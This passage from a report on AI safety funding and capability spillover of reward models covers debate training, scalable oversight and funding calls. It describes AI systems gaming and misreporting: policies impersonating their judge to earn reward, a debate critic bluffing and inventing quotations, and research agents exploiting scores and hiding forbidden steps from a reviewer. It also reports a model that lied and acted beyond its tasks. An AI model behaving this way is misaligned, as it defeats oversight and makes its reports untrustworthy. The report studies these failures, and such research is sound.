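| Mathematics with answer checker | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with general reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so tidier formatting explains only part of the gain. The judge may also account for only part of it. Training on the mathematics prompts, which contained almost no programming, raised the coding score by 24.4 points, so reinforcement learning probably brought out abilities that the base model already had. The general reward model's clearest advantage is in conversation, which customers value but which is weak evidence about safety. None of the benchmarks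 tested safety.

A developer who already has a decent judge may gain little from a better one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on choosing the best of four answers. When 113 reward models each picked from 16 answers per prompt, their RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. But when the team used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest scorers produced worse policies because they came from a different family of models than the policy. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

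Yin and colleagues saw a similar plateau. Replacing their 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 3- or 4-billion-parameter one made little difference to mathematics or Arena-Hard scores, but it lowered GPQA scores by 6 to 7 points and AlpacaEval scores by 7 to 8.

Verifier quality mattered far more on problems with complicated answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions, than on problems with simple numerical answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same problems with three verifiers. On the problems with complicated answers, the model's average score across reasoning benchmarks rose from 13.3 before training to 16.3 with a rule-based checker and 31.8 with a strong language model as the verifier. It fell to 9.5 with a small verifier that agreed with people on 83% of difficult cases. On problems with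 simple numerical answers, all three verifiers gave results between 28.7 and 30.5. Better judging therefore has the most capability spillover on tasks where answers are hard to check, which are also the tasks that most concern safety researchers.

More recent work has improved the judge in other ways:

- *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tried several judges while keeping everything else fixed. A probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised a policy's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643, and it trained a better policy than a larger judge that wrote out its verdicts. The 2026 paper also found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not fully predict its value in training.
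- Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave more weight to confident judges and excluded outputs on which the judges strongly disagreed. This beat every single judge on HealthBench and GPQA, whereas simply averaging the scores did not beat the best one.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) trained a model to write better rubrics. Rewards from these rubrics raised a small policy's AlpacaEval win rate by 55.83% over the original policy, but by only 6.57% over the best existing way of writing rubrics. Most of the benefit came from using rubrics at all.

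General judges may also have little room left to improve on safety. RewardBench 2 averages scores on six equally weighted subjects, including safety. The best model in the 2025 results scored 96.7% on safety, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions. It lost 95.2 points in total across the six subjects, only 3.3 of them on safety. A team trying to top that leaderboard would spend nearly all its effort on competence and factual accuracy.

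### Alignment work that made better products

Research of this kind has improved both safety and capability from the start. In 2022, OpenAI presented InstructGPT as a way to align language models with what users want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human comparisons, and people preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a much larger GPT-3. The smaller model was far more useful, although it had not learned more facts. The method became a standard part of building chatbots.

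A year later OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* applied the idea to mathematics. It used process supervision, in which the reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The alignment argument was that a model should learn reasoning that people endorse, not just reach correct answers by any route. The method also picked out correct solutions more often than scoring only final answers did. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both aims, lists process supervision alongside scalable oversight.

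### Critics, debate and checkable answers

Scalable oversight has to help people or weaker models judge stronger models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reports an early Anthropic experiment whose results suggested that researchers could study this problem with the models available at the time. Most later methods add a second source of information about the answer.

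A critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's work. In debate, two models argue before a judge, and each earns reward for winning. Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a small verifier can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier research on all three. Critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but they also invent problems. Larger models are better critics, but their own answers are harder to criticise. Prover-verifier games reward reasoning that is easy to follow, but such reasoning can still reach a false conclusion.

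Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and abstract puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In one of the two conditions, a critic first agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. The critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

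The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which the judge approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often in the three successful pairings. This matters in training because approving a wrong answer reinforces it, which is worse than withholding a reward from a right one. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement and used more compute than a single critique.

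### Training with a debate

A critic that helps a judge on fixed answers may not help once a policy learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this by training one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, in two roles. As "Alice" it solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it criticised the solution in at most 50 to 150 words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

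When another copy was trained with the same judge but no critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
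|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Checker that knows the right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the lone judge and the perfect checker. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic and declined without one. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would not know when to stop training. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because half of each batch trained the critic.

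The behaviour of the critic, Bob, was less encouraging. With no word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. One version of Bob's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. A rebuttal from Alice made that judge more reliable, although Alice also used capital letters and accusations to win.

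Alice and Bob share the same parameters, so the model that learned better mathematics also practised bluffing. The experiment did not measure whether the bluffing carries over to ordinary conversations, which would be sensible to check before using debate to train a product.

### Is scalable oversight capability research?

*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, a post on an alignment forum, criticises such work as mostly capability research. A common motivating example for scalable oversight is the "AI CEO", a system whose decisions would be too complex for people to evaluate. Someone who thinks developers should stick to tasks people can judge will see a method for training such a system as enabling it. The post considers the defence that others will do the research anyway, but warns that this stops applying once one person's choice can shift what a whole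 field considers acceptable. A commenter adds that capability researchers will pursue plain accuracy without others' help.

Elasky and colleagues' results fit the description of late-stage capability work. The three pairings that benefited from a critic were the most capable they tested. If that pattern holds, critics will add little until models improve, and will become more useful as developers run out of people who can grade the outputs.

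The reply is that without better oversight, developers will train strong systems on errors that people miss. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* presents this as the core problem for the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute. He argues that current methods cannot supervise tasks that have no existing human standard, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. The policy that learned to impersonate its judge shows how this can happen, as does Wen, Zhong and colleagues' finding that training on hurried human approval made answers more convincing but no more accurate.

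Companies have little commercial reason to look for errors that customers also miss, or to test whether a model behaves well only while someone is checking. Whether an oversight project addresses those cases depends largely on whether its experiments include a system that tries to mislead the judge.

| Experiment | Who tries to mislead the judge? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Nobody has instructions to; both models argue for their own view | Accuracy |
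| Kenton and colleagues, main test | The policy, when a trick earns more reward | Accuracy, and resistance to tricks found in training |
| Kenton and colleagues, misleading instructions | A policy told to give wrong answers | Whether the reward overrides the instruction |

The test with misleading instructions is a weak test of resistance to deception. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, and she sometimes gave this away by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. Training soon taught her to ignore the instruction, because correct answers were the easier way to win. She ended up about as accurate as usual, with or without a critic. A model with a goal of its own might instead answer correctly throughout training and deceive people later. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave learned misbehaviour to future work.

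Some experiments do give the judge a dishonest adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three from 2023 and 2024 in which a single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Both human and model judges were less accurate with that adviser than with a debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. These studies measure resistance to deception more directly, but the adviser lied because the researchers assigned it a side. Elasky and colleagues note that such assignments can make a lone adviser look worse than it would be in practice.

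*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also had a debater defend a wrong answer. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people, about scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. They recorded what people believed beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from existing knowledge. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0, so it is not evidence of an effect. Weaker AI judges did not benefit from debate, which is a problem for developers who want to replace human judges with AI.

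On this evidence, the charge is fair for experiments that measure only accuracy, including most work on rubrics and reasoning reward models. It is less fair for debate training, where the largest benefit was a judge that stayed reliable even as training pushed the policy to exploit its weaknesses. None of these experiments tested whether a critic would expose a policy trained to hide a goal. That test would matter especially for debate between two copies of one model, since a copy with a hidden goal might avoid exposing the other.

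Even a successful test would not show how far the method scales. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate was the most successful, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system grew stronger. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues against prioritizing making models better at alignment research now, because that ability will probably come with general progress and trust in the models is the more likely bottleneck.

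### Moving a general judge towards safety

The simplest change is to stop competence from making up for a safety failure. In the ibuprofen rubric, a developer can do this by setting the reward to zero whenever an answer fails the honesty criterion. The dishonest answer then drops from 0.75 to 0, the honest and fairly helpful one keeps its 0.72, and the honest but useless one earns only 0.25. Raising the weight on honesty works less well. The weight would have to exceed 2.7 to outweigh all the other criteria combined, and an honest but useless answer would then earn more than half the full reward.

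*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a softer version that adds separate penalties for safety and reliability to a general reward model's score. *MetaRubric* adjusts the weights of its criteria according to the policy's mistakes, but limits the changes and keeps the criteria in order of severity, so a minor point about style cannot outweigh a serious problem.

A strict rule makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, because one wrong verdict can remove the whole reward or let a dishonest answer through. Using several judges can reduce this risk. Liu, Harrington and colleagues excluded outputs on which the judges disagreed, which keeps the policy from earning a reward by fooling only one of them. But this also removes some of the hard cases the policy could have learned from, and it does not help when all the judges make the same mistake.

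The choice of training data also affects whether this research favours safety over capability. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes work at the research organisation Transluce on training specialised overseers with large amounts of safety-relevant data instead of general preferences. Some of these models search for situations that make a system fail, and a tool called Docent turns vague descriptions of bad behaviour into concrete rubrics. For building a better coding assistant, a collection of such failures is much less useful than a new method for training judges.

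Developers can also use AI-assisted human judgement for tasks that people already judge fairly well. *Quick thoughts* suggests using both unaided and AI-assisted human judgements as safety filters. This makes the system more reliable without extending it to work that nobody could supervise before.

A funder should ask of a general judge, as of a lie detector, how accurate it remains after a policy has trained against it, including a policy that researchers have taught to deceive. If the only gains over a run that uses an ordinary judge and the same compute are in mathematics and code, the project has built a better capability tool.

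## How researchers weigh safety gains against capability gains

A judge that is hard to fool may also make models better at mathematics. Benchmarks can measure both effects, but a funder has to decide how much extra capability is acceptable in return for a gain in safety. Some researchers would avoid almost any capability gain. Others would weigh it against the benefits, or even welcome it because it encourages companies to adopt safer methods. They disagree about how dangerous faster progress is, and about facts such as how much one project speeds up the whole field and whether a company would soon have done the same work.

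### Keeping spillover close to zero

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to keep capability spillover as small as possible. Hendrycks accepts that the balance between safety and capability ultimately matters most, so a project with some spillover could in principle do more good than one with none. But he does not want researchers to choose projects by estimating that balance. The estimates are very uncertain, and the people who make them often work for employers competing to build more capable models, which gives them a reason to prefer one answer. A fixed rule to minimize spillover leaves less room for wishful thinking.

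The rule concerns measurable general abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction, and does not forbid everything that makes a product easier to sell. Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that companies are more likely to release a system that seems safe, and that this could bring forward dangerous AI. They consider the effect very small compared with the effect of direct capability research. They add that anyone who objected to this effect would also have to object to public discussion of AI risk, which may attract investment too.

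They also think that following the rule requires little sacrifice, because researchers can study many safety problems without improving general ability. In one of their examples, more accurate image classifiers were also better at detecting unfamiliar images. But if that trend continued, a perfectly accurate classifier would reach an AUROC of only about 88% on this task. Improving detection further requires methods designed for that purpose, and these usually leave general accuracy unchanged.

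The rule is less convincing when the best available safety project has some capability spillover, because it applies equally whether the project would prevent a trivial failure or a catastrophic one. Hendrycks and his co-authors would accept more spillover if safety research could no longer advance without it, but they see plenty of safety work that avoids it.

### Judging the net effect

Paul Christiano, who led early research at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), prefers to estimate the trade-off. He takes a project's contribution to safety and subtracts how much it accelerates AI progress, multiplied by some exchange rate. By this standard, a project that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability is better than one that adds 1 unit of safety and no capability. He thinks refusing all projects like the first would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety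 for a small delay in AI progress.

Christiano thinks the delay would be small because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed anything up. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, he estimates that they would accelerate overall progress by less than 1%. Adding the same number of people to capability research would accelerate it by only about 3%, because each extra researcher contributes less and progress also depends on computing power. He calls these rough guesses and complains that the other side has offered no reasonable calculation. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building larger models early to study their safety problems, since researchers can do that work later, when such models exist anyway.

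In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) applies this reasoning to his own work. He argues that researchers learn more about the harder problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) once they have built a basic solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious methods such as debate also need RLHF's main component, a reward learned from an expensive overseer.

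As for the harm, he argues that RLHF made little difference to profits, because training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He also doubts that holding RLHF back would have gained much useful time. People would have underestimated language models for longer, then invested faster once they noticed what the models could do. He also expects most effective safety work to happen later, on systems closer to being dangerous. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

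A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimates that the harm is far higher. The critic equates ChatGPT's effect on the race between AI companies with about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, and attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replies that the free chat interface mattered more than the training method, and that the public would soon have noticed how good language models had become anyway.

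Neither estimate is based on measurements. Christiano was judging his own work, which is the situation Hendrycks worries about. But the critic's figure gives one component most of the credit for a product that also had a better underlying model and a new audience. Even Christiano does not defend all RLHF research. He wants each project to show that it addresses an important failure, such as a model not giving users information it has. A general judge that only raises average helpfulness would not meet that condition.

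### What would have happened anyway

The argument over RLHF depends heavily on who else would have developed it. A project's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a company would have published the same reward model three months later, the project brings the model's safety benefits and capability gains forward by three months. Work that developers would soon do anyway therefore has little safety value and does little harm by advancing capabilities.

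Christiano defends RLHF by arguing that the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. But the same argument reduces the credit he can claim for RLHF's safety benefits. His critic recalls that people who worked on RLHF used to say it might well not happen without them. Christiano answers that he always expected someone to do it sooner or later but still thought the work was valuable.

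A project's safety and capability gains are not always equally likely to happen without it. Suppose a team trains a judge to catch mathematical errors and then tests whether it can also expose a policy that hides a goal. Companies want the first result and would probably get it soon, but they have less reason to run the second test, so most of what the team adds is safety. The balance is much worse if a team invents an unusual scoring method and applies it to a safety problem that companies are already solving. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to speed up AI but could speed it up by more, because someone else will probably have a mainstream idea within months or a few years.

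Companies now have a strong commercial reason to fix some alignment failures. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up a major product improvement by cancelling it.

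One cancelled release at one company is some evidence, though limited, that developers will fund work to reduce lying and unauthorised actions that show up in their own tests. If they do, outside funding for the same work adds less.

The cancellation also shows how a safety method can speed up the release of capable models without raising any benchmark score. A reward that got GPT-6.1 Astra past its tests would have put a more autonomous agent into use. That would have been good if the reward had made the model honest, but bad if the model had learned to lie in ways the tests could not detect.

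### Safety methods that companies want

Some researchers look for methods that improve both safety and performance. The alignment tax, a broader version of the safety tax, is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, and it is negative if alignment makes the system more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that commercial pressure towards more powerful AI is too strong to resist, so the best safety method would be one that even a company indifferent to safety would have to adopt to stay competitive. Its main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and which every leading developer now uses in some form.

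The post also reports a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers with grant funding. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing alignment and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work than they were. A strict version of Hendrycks's rule is therefore unpopular among the researchers it would apply to. Their disagreement is weak evidence that the rule is wrong, since many of them do work that it would restrict.

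One commenter argues that RLHF improves performance only because raters reward helpfulness along with harmlessness. If they rewarded helpfulness alone, the commenter reasons, the model would probably be at least as capable, so rewarding harmlessness still reduces capability. Mu and colleagues' MMLU scores fit this view, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Another commenter points out that even if alignment work makes AI more useful on average, a dangerous system may be easier to build than a safe one.

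A company will keep a safety method for commercial reasons only if removing it would hurt performance. An honesty criterion in a rubric does not meet this condition, because the company can delete it and keep the rest. Kenton and colleagues' debate training is more likely to meet it, because the critic that stopped the policy from tricking its judge also kept the policy's performance in mathematics from getting worse. A developer can check whether a method meets the condition by training again without the safety component and seeing whether the performance gain remains.

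This position is closer to Hendrycks's than it first appears. *Safetywashing*, which he co-wrote, describes the ideal as finding training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that safety would improve as companies pursued their own interests.

### Work that has to be done in sequence

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares argues that research can advance alignment more than capabilities and still not be worthwhile. He imagines that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided among many people working at once. The other 100 consist of four lines of research that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 person-years of divisible work but brings AGI forward by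 two years leaves only 24 years, which is too little time to finish the other four lines of research.

By this reasoning, most work on reward models is a poor use of time. Many teams can work at the same time on collecting examples of deceptive answers or testing probes on current models, and Soares thinks research close to the behaviour of existing systems is the easiest to divide. He thinks sequential work is mostly theoretical. For instance, researchers might have to explain what it means for a model to hold a belief before they can develop a sound method of rewarding honesty.

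Every year seems decisive in the example because AGI arrives just after the research would finish. Bringing AGI forward by two years would make no difference if it were 20 years away, because the 25-year research would be unfinished either way, or if it were 40 years away, because the research would already be done. When nobody knows the dates, the expected harm from delaying the research or accelerating AGI depends on the chance that the essential work would have finished in exactly the period lost. That chance is small for a project that brings AGI forward by a few days, although the loss could be enormous.

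Several replies also question how much of the work is sequential. One commenter suggests that practical alignment methods, without a complete theory, might be good enough for systems up to a certain level, and that those systems could help align the next ones. Another notes that the examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, whereas engineering goes much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. A defender of Soares answers that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve.

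### Doubts about the labels

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems reasonably well but are misleading as labels for research. Discoveries often prove useful in unexpected areas. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult may consider most existing safety work useless or harmful. Much of machine learning fits neither label because it improves performance only on narrow tasks.

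Ngo would instead favour research that focuses on a model's worst behaviour, and research that explains the thinking behind a model's behaviour. Cundy and Gleave's search for lies that survive training against a detector meets the first criterion, while work to raise a policy's average HealthBench score does not. On the second criterion, a probe that reads a model's activations may explain more than a judge that sees only the text.

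One reply to Ngo proposes counting work as alignment research if its main aim is to make AI systems aligned. Ngo objects that readers would have to find out what a researcher cares about before classifying a paper, and that funders would end up favouring people who use the right language. A researcher's aim is a particularly poor guide to classifying work on reward models, because the same method works for anyone who has it.

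Ngo's criteria have a similar weakness. Representation engineering does well on his second criterion because it examines a model's internal states, but Ribeiro and Devanbu used it to pick out correct programs. His criteria can help a funder find promising work, but the funder would still need to measure how much that work raises general ability.

### A simple model of the choice

A short formula can combine the size of each effect with the chance that it would have happened anyway:

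$$\text{value} = S(1-a) - kC(1-b).$$

S is the project's safety gain and C is its capability gain, both measured against an equal-compute baseline. The variable a is the chance that the safety gain would come soon without the project, and b is the same chance for the capability gain. The weight k is how many units of safety the funder would give up to avoid one unit of capability spillover.

Suppose two proposals cost the same, one to build a deception detector and the other to build a better general judge. The numbers in this example are invented.

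| | Deception detector | General judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain, S | 6 | 10 |
| Chance that it comes soon anyway, a | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Capability gain, C | 1 | 8 |
| Chance that it comes soon anyway, b | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value | 4.2 − 0.5k | 5 − 2k |

A funder who does not mind faster AI progress sets k at 0 and prefers the judge, by 5 to 4.2. With k at 1, the detector wins by 3.7 to 3. The order flips where the two values are equal:

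$$4.2 - 0.5k = 5 - 2k, \qquad k = \frac{0.8}{1.5} \approx 0.53.$$

The judge does more harm than good once k is above 2.5, while the detector is worth funding until k reaches 8.4.

The flipping point is very sensitive to the other numbers. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Detector | Judge | The judge is better when k is |
|---|---|---|---|
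| None | 4.2 − 0.5k | 5 − 2k | below 0.53 |
| The judge's capability gain is likelier to come anyway (b = 0.9) | 4.2 − 0.5k | 5 − 0.8k | below 2.67 |
| The judge's safety gain is likelier to come anyway (a = 0.6) | 4.2 − 0.5k | 4 − 2k | never |
| Companies will probably build the detector themselves (a = 0.7) | 1.8 − 0.5k | 5 − 2k | below 2.13 |
| Companies have only an even chance of adopting the detector | 2.1 − 0.25k | 5 − 2k | below 1.66 |

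Two funders who agree completely about the danger of faster progress could therefore choose differently because one thinks rival teams are a little closer to the same result. Hendrycks's concern about motivated reasoning also applies here, since a team that wants money for its general judge only has to argue that b is 0.9 instead of 0.75, and nobody can prove it wrong. Someone other than the applicant should therefore estimate a and b.

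The formula fits Christiano's approach best because he thinks in terms of an exchange rate. Hendrycks would in practice reject the judge for its large capability gain, without estimating b. Advocates of a negative alignment tax would focus mostly on the chance of adoption in the last row. The formula fits Soares's argument worst because he thinks the harm of losing a year depends on whether essential work would have finished in that year, so no single value of k is right for every project.

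The safety gain, S, can also be negative, as it would be if training with a detector teaches a policy to hide its lies and a company then trusts the policy more. In that case, no value of a or k will make the project worth funding.

### When AI systems do the research

AI agents can now do some of this research at low cost. In Wen and colleagues' work on training a strong model with a weak model's labels, nine agents worked a total of 800 hours over five days. Anthropic reports that this cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Chen and colleagues, who worked on ten alignment failures, put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, not counting training runs, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

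The researchers also asked 28 people with experience of safety research to propose methods for the same benchmarks, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human ideas after an average of six hours. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. In a separate test, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the trained model scored close to the released model on the ten failures.

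Both a and b rise when agents can do the research quickly. If a team of agents can find a better reward for an existing benchmark in a few days, someone will probably do it soon, so a human project to do the same adds little safety and little spillover. People can add more where no good benchmark exists. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without exploiting them.

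Agents work best on goals with a clear score, so research tends to focus on those goals. Chen and colleagues chose failures such as sycophancy and jailbreaks partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They left out problems such as scalable oversight that are hard to score. Mathematics and programming have clearer scores than most safety problems, so automated research will probably advance capability faster than safety unless someone deliberately directs the agents elsewhere.

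The agents also exploit their scores, much as a policy exploits a reward model. On the mathematics task, Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could label solutions without learning anything about supervision. On the coding task, they identified which model had written each solution and which models were usually correct. Limiting how often the agents could check their score prevented this only when the limit was about ten checks in hundreds of hours.

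Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. A safety gain reported by a team of agents therefore needs to be checked with a test the agents have never seen.

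More agents do not speed up every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of automated research wrongly assume that any number of researchers can work usefully at once. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each attempt needed about 30 minutes of training, so one agent could make at most 96 attempts in a row within the 48-hour limit, regardless of how many others were running. This supports part of Soares's argument. When work that can be split among agents gets faster, the steps that must be done in order take up a larger share of the time.

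Computing power for testing ideas may also run short. *Safetywashing* warns that if AI systems take over AI research, safety teams may get only a small share of compute and could waste it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent. A safety team that uses its share to build a better general judge is doing work that capability teams would probably have done with their own. It could instead train policies to deceive a detector and test whether the detector still works.

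Automated research could at least make spillover easier to track. Chen and colleagues' system already rejects methods that clearly lower general benchmark scores. It could also report which methods raise scores above an equal-compute baseline, which would require one extra training run for each model. Funders would then have a measurement of C for hundreds of methods, but would still have to judge a and b themselves.

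## How funders choose

Few teams can measure capability spillover before they have funding to run experiments, so funders have to judge most proposals on written plans. Most of the calls for proposals compared here have no criterion on spillover, but some contain other rules that tend to favour safety over capability.

### What the calls offer and require

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced about $40 million for 21 areas of technical safety research. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic organisation, ran a call for proposals in 2026 based on its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026).

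Britain's AI Security Institute runs two relevant programmes. Its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* covers the larger one, which launched in 2025 with money from governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Grants* describes the smaller Challenge Fund.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a joint 2026 funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. It concerns risks from interactions between AI agents with different owners. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab also offers grants, which it describes in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

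| Call | Amount per project | Most relevant topics | Is capability spillover a stated criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | Fooled human raters, lie detectors, tests of oversight | Not for these topics, and another topic welcomes some capability gains |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | Validity of detectors, oversight of superhuman models | No, but applicants must argue that the work reduces risk |
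| Alignment Project, 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | Alignment and control | No |
| Challenge Fund, 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | AI safety and security | No, but the research should be unlikely to happen otherwise |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 | Up to $1 million | Systems of many agents with different owners | Yes |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits | Reward hacking, attempts to fool monitors | No, but one suggested project measures something similar |

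### A rule against capability work

The clearest rule is in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*. The joint call excludes work that aims mainly to make agents more capable and has no clear safety motivation. A project is also ineligible, "regardless of framing", if it mainly improves task performance and safety is only a minor part of it. A proposal for a general helpfulness judge tested only on mathematics and code would therefore be ineligible, even if it repeatedly mentioned oversight.

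Reviewers also consider "philanthropic fit", or whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. A reward that reduces refusals of harmless requests would do badly on this criterion because customers already complain about such refusals, which gives companies a reason to fix them. The call excludes commercial product development for the same reason.

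The call excludes most reward model proposals because it doesn't cover work on aligning or overseeing individual agents, or solutions that depend on one party controlling every agent. Debate training would probably be ineligible, since one developer normally runs both debaters. A team could still propose a verifier that checks whether agents from rival companies have kept an agreement, provided it tests the verifier on a realistic system of many agents.

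The rule on capability also depends on a project's main contribution, not the size of its capability gain. In the invented comparison between a deception detector and a general judge, the judge added 10 units of safety and 8 of capability. A reviewer could reasonably call safety its main contribution and accept it despite the large capability gain.

The Challenge Fund seeks research that would not happen without its grant, so any capability gain results from the grant, as does the safety gain. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers whether companies would solve the safety problem without a grant. This test is better targeted, but it still does not measure how much the research would also advance capabilities.

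### Does oversight change what the policy learns?

Schmidt Sciences requires applicants to argue plausibly that their project will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems. They can do this without any measurements, so the requirement is a weak filter by itself. The research agenda is more demanding because it includes the question of when oversight constrains the goals a model learns "rather than merely improving supervised-task performance".

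This distinction would change how a team tests a new judge. Suppose training with the judge raises a policy's mathematics score from 70% to 76%. The policy has improved at the supervised task, but to learn about its goals, the team would also have to test it in new situations where cheating is rewarded and nobody seems to be checking. Kenton and colleagues left such tests of debate training to future work.

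Schmidt Sciences also asks what evidence would justify relying on a lie detector when deciding whether to release a model, and what result would show this to be wrong. It wants evaluations that remain valid when someone optimises against them, and oversight that still works when several judges make the same mistake. High accuracy on a fixed test set would not meet any of these requests. The common reasons for rejection listed in the call include proposing a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures the right thing and failing to explain what a negative result would teach.

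However, some of the agenda's other questions could lead to capability research. For example, Schmidt Sciences asks whether models can learn from partial supervision of their reasoning as well as from their final answers. A developer who wanted better mathematical reasoning would ask the same question. A project on it would fit the agenda even if all its benefits were in mathematics, so a reviewer could reject it only under the risk reduction requirement.

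### Open Philanthropy's indirect filters

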